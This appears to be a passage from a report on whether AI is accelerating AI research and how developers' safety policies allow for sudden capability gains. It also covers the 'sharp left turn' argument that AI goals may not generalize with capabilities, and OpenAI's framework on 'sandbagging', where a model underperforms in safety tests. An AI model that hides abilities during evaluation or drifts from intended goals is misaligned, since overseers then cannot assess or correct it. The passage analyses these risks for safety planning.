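1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so their growth rates add. Suppose that progress used to be 3 units a year, 1 from compute and 2 from software. To reach 6 units with compute still adding 1, software must add 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If compute and software had contributed equally, the factor would be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
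2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so software progress is proportional to √labour × √(experiment compute). If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ones sooner, so after several months the same pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times.

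The last step is the least exact. Against a starting point of 6.25 (2.5 squared), a requirement of 10 means the same rate of software progress takes about 26% more research effort than on the old path. Cotra also stresses that a tenfold speed-up is worth more than ten times as many researchers, because a large team duplicates work and has to coordinate. She compares the speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

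The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. It assumes that compute supplied a third of earlier progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up, and it doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the labour weight of 0.55, while a weight of 0.3 means that experiments matter much more than labour.

| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed, weight 0.55 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
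|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 12 times | 16 times | 100 times |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses, then at equal weights it would have had to make researchers about 3.7 times faster. That is closer to Kwa's estimate from code than to 10 times.

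Cotra finds it striking that her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, since her range is wide and people have misjudged their own speed before. The calculation also assumes the doubling, so it can't confirm it. It does show that a modest-sounding change in overall progress implies a very large change in daily research work. If better AI then speeds up researchers further, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

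### When software alone could run away

Whether the feedback would sustain itself depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency more than once, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

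In the growth equation from the earlier debate, r is λ/β. Software efficiency grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency. So for a period of steady growth, one can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that. Forethought settles on 6 months for both, which is a fourfold gain each year. At that rate, r is above 1 if research effort grew less than fourfold a year. Forethought measures effort by the number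 of human researchers and concludes that software probably improved faster than effort grew.

Efficiency has grown at very different rates in other fields, so r could be lower or higher there. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled only every 16 months, and nearly half of the algorithm families in one survey of general computing barely improved. Training efficiency doubled every four to six months in language translation, every four months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. These last three estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods. None of the figures includes new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more than efficiency.

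Compute for experiments, one of the two obstacles that Forethought examines, can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in one year software efficiency doubled twice, the number of researchers doubled once, and experiment compute tripled, which is Kwa's rate for compute as a whole. If only researchers count, r is 2. If labour and compute matter equally, their combination grew by about 1.3 doublings, so each doubling of the combination brought 1.55 doublings of software efficiency. With the chips fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles only the labour, which is half a doubling of the combination and brings 0.77 further doublings of software efficiency. Progress slows down because each doubling leads to less than one more.

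Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. In this simple model, the reply works only if the compute needed per experiment falls faster than it used to. Past reductions contributed to past progress, and counting them lowers the estimated return on effort by just enough to cancel the benefit. AI researchers might well choose experiments better than people do, but the historical record isn't evidence that they will.

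The other obstacle is training time. A new generation of AI can take months to train, however quickly its designers work. When efficiency doubles, a developer can train either an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools around an existing model, don't need a full training run. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion.

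Even if r is below 1, progress could be much faster than it is now for some time after AI research is fully automated, because developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. AI research is not yet fully automated. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

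### The case against compounding

The most persuasive objection applies even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times faster, and their speed then stays constant. Progress would speed up at first, but researchers would exhaust the easier ideas sooner, and growth would gradually return to its old rate. Anthropic would stay permanently ahead of its old path, but the gap would stop growing.

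In the example above, AI's contribution to labour would have to grow about 15-fold every year just to maintain the doubled pace, with software progress running at 2.5 times its old speed. The available measures are growing more slowly. Anthropic staff reported a median speed-up of 4 in March and an average of about 12 in October, an annual rate of less than sevenfold even if the answers are accurate and the surveys are treated as comparable. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. These comparisons are crude, because the 15-fold figure depends on invented growth rates, but they show that a large speed-up does not automatically compound.

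The overall gain also depends on which work AI speeds up. In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. One of its researchers told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Every additional experiment needs compute, so faster engineering can leave researchers waiting for chips instead. As with Engelbart's tools, the work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the gain. If that work takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double output.

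Progress has also sped up before without this feedback. The commenter matheus popst points out on the Alignment Forum that the Epoch index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. He suspects that scaling up new methods gave progress a temporary boost, as in the earlier argument about reinforcement learning. For 2026, the main counterargument is METR's 80% estimate, but the evidence for that estimate is largely redacted.

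A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does, as in the earlier example of human and AI output. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds this pattern in revenue, where OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Benchmark records could accelerate in the same way if a company that was already improving faster than the others takes the lead.

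Those who think AI progress is compounding can answer that sceptical forecasts have done badly this year. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR also looked for bottlenecks, with better access than any outside critic, and reported none. Still, its public data show one change of pace, from October 2025, and a single step up looks much the same as the start of a continuing climb.

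### What the next year could show

The clearest test is whether the pace changes again. The table shows how much progress Anthropic would make from October 2026, in years of progress at its old rate. In each case, the pace starts at twice the old rate and changes by a constant percentage each month.

| Pace over the year | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2 to 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
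| Stays at 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

After six months, a steady pace and a compounding one differ by about two months of progress at the old rate, which is too little to detect with benchmarks this noisy. After a year, the gap is nearly 11 months. Measuring it would require harder tests than the current ones, because Anthropic's models are close to the top of many benchmarks, and progress would appear to slow once scores reached the maximum.

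A more direct measure is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If software progress runs at 2.5 times its old speed, the time it takes for this compute to halve should have dropped from about 6 months to 2.4, and it should keep shrinking if the gains compound. Developers could publish this halving time without revealing their methods. To separate AI's effect from that of hiring, they would also have to report how many researchers they employ and how much compute those researchers use for experiments.

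Compute bottlenecks should show up inside the companies first. If researchers spend more time waiting for chips while AI gets better at writing code, further gains in coding will add less and less. If AI begins to choose good experiments, the same compute should produce more results. Google DeepMind's 88% would also be worth tracking, because a fall would mean that human attention was limiting fewer of the changes.

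METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. Those dates would show whether the time between model generations is shrinking, which public release dates can hide. A controlled experiment could still help if it gave some teams the newest internal model and others the previous one, because nobody would have to work without AI.

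## 2022 to 2026: how safety planning allows for sudden gains

When a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the result is a guide to the next model only if the ability grows gradually. A low score then leaves time to prepare safeguards. If the ability can appear between one model and the next, the developer may discover it only after training, when someone could already steal the model, or after release. Ganguli and colleagues raised this concern in 2022, arguing that developers could predict a model's loss but not its abilities.

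### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expected a more serious surprise, a "sharp left turn" in which AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond those of their training, including some that would let them reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicted that their alignment (pursuing what their developers intended) would not generalize along with their capabilities. In a follow-up post, he wrote that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

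The usual reason for expecting this difference is that seeing results helps a system correct false beliefs but not unwanted goals. A program with a bug crashes, for example, and a system can improve its reasoning in any domain where it sees such failures. But a capable system can have the wrong goal without making any factual mistake for results to expose. Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, which produced desires that usually had that effect. People later invented contraception, which weakened the link between those desires and having children, and the desires did not change to restore it.

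If this is right, good behaviour in earlier tests is weak evidence, because the intended goal and a wrong one may lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested. The grammar models of Zhao and colleagues are a small-scale parallel, since testing them on new kinds of sentences was the only way to tell which rule each had learned.

Some critics argue the reverse, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about, so a model that has learned from human writing what people consider cruel may recognize cruelty in situations it could never have created. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. The optimistic case is stronger if people keep checking and correcting the system than if the system learns largely by itself. The review's conclusion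 is mostly pessimistic.

Another response is to separate the generalization of capabilities from the generalization of goals. According to Longterm Wiki, the posts titled *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* do this. A model could gain many abilities at once and still do what its developers want, or its goals could drift while its abilities improve smoothly. Evidence of sudden gains therefore supports only the part of Soares's prediction that concerns capabilities.

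Schaeffer's view that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming challenges the same half. The record so far supports him in that nobody has observed all abilities jump together. The experiments found jumps in single skills, and the arrival of reasoning models brought a gain equal to about nine months of earlier progress. But particular abilities are harder to foresee. Snell and colleagues could forecast abilities that their models did not yet show, but only for models trained with about two to four times as much compute. Even a perfect forecast of a system's capabilities would not cover what the system will use them for.

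### A sixfold buffer

The clearest numerical safety margin is in the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023 and since replaced. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in finetuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level.

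Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units, sees no warning and tests again at 396. The second test gives the warning while effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while staff finish the evaluation. Without a buffer, the developer might test at 599 units and not again until 2,396, about four times the danger level.

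This works only if the test can detect something at 100 units, which can be hard. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 55% of the problems, but a version trained with a sixth of the compute would probably have solved only 5–9%. To give warning at that point, a test would have had to trigger at a score barely distinguishable from that of much weaker models. With a sharper jump, like the broken power law described earlier, there would be almost nothing to detect.

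To look for early signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help, Anthropic planned to use simpler tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. A model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing it. This approach works well for jumps that come from strict scoring, but it doesn't help if the model lacks one essential component and nobody knows which easier task would reveal its absence.

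The buffer also depended on what the developer did after a warning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before the next level.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

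The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold interval and set the calendar interval at six months. Full testing had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold before the next round of testing, barring surprising advances in widely available methods. Staff also had to forecast informally how further training and better methods would change the results. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit the next increase in training to less than fourfold.

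The same version included an early checkpoint for AI research, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR estimates that the longest time horizon rose from 2 hours in April 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Models therefore passed through a range like this in less than a year, and this fast, steady growth used up much of the warning time without any sudden jump. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the judgment was becoming more subjective.

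The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, rather than using a compute interval or a numerical buffer. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed for certain risks, it must also analyse that model separately. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do this after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

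More can change between reports when progress is faster. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the usual 9-fold.

| Time between checks | Growth at the normal rate | Growth at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

Six months of growth would fit within the old sixfold buffer at the normal rate, but not at the doubled rate. A calendar interval is therefore useful against many small, unmeasured improvements, but less useful against feedback growth. A compute interval adjusts automatically, since a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 at the doubled rate. The rule about significantly more capable models could make up for the calendar interval's weakness, but only if Anthropic notices the difference in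 capability soon enough.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration deals with feedback more directly. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have an outside organization review the report. This requirement makes it harder for the company to overlook a change of pace, but the review can take up to 30 days and cannot stop a jump that has already happened.

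Anthropic has also narrowed its commitment to stop. It now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have stronger protections. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Earlier warning is less useful if competition prevents the company from acting on it.

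### When a tested model gets better

A model can become more capable after a test without further pretraining. Users may find better prompts, connect it to software tools or finetune it on examples. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, greatly improved the mathematics scores of large models without changing their parameters.

In the example above, the developer found no warning at 99 units. If a new method then makes the model as good as one trained with seven times the compute, the model reaches the equivalent of 693 units and passes the danger level. If the developer has also increased training compute fourfold since the last test, a gain of just over 1.5 times is enough. The arrival of reasoning models was a large gain of this kind. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of 9-fold a year, nine months of progress is a 5.2-fold increase in effective compute, which would use up most of a sixfold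 buffer at once.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for such gains. The company tested models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and considered what a realistic attacker could achieve with finetuning, expert prompts and supporting software. It left some margin for improvements in the months after a test, but called their size very difficult to estimate. It also used a calendar interval because it had no measure of how much these methods added.

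How much protection the headroom gives depends on the quality of the original test. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. A later test with those techniques could show a jump even though the model had not changed. Retesting also helps only while the developer controls the model, because the developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers but not to a stolen copy.

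OpenAI adjusted its testing for a similar reason. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before and allow more frequent releases. OpenAI therefore wants tests it can run often, with occasional deeper investigations to check them. A rule based only on pretraining compute could miss these gains.

The framework also covers "sandbagging", when a model does worse in a safety test than it would in real use. This could look like a sudden gain after release, even though the model had the ability all along. OpenAI proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. More frequent tests or a compute buffer would not help if the model underperformed in every test.

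### Two thresholds and a warning during training

OpenAI has two danger levels for each type of risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Reaching the lower level can serve as a warning of the higher one, provided that models don't pass both at once.

For AI that improves itself, "High" means that a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One sign of "Critical" is a research agent better than any human. The other is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024, perhaps four weeks. At that speed, three months would produce roughly three generations. OpenAI rightly calls this second sign a lagging indicator, because it can confirm runaway feedback but not give much warning of it.

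*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the framework gave no details of the capability tests and had not yet specified the safeguards for the "Critical" level. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified them.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work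 out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In this case, testing during development gave a warning before release, but only after OpenAI had trained a model that might already be past the threshold. A buffer is supposed to prevent that kind of overshoot. The warning is not evidence of a sudden jump, since a steadily improving model could also cross the threshold between two evaluations.

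Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a check before the kind of training that produced the reasoning models, regardless of the time elapsed or the amount of pretraining compute. It could prevent a developer from starting a risky run without safeguards, but the documentation would still depend on a forecast of what the run will produce. OpenAI doubts that such safety arguments can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

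Governments now rely partly on these company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official safety framework under California's frontier AI law. It is also the public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publication lets outsiders compare what a developer does with what it promised, but they still can't tell whether the promised tests would detect an ability before it becomes dangerous.
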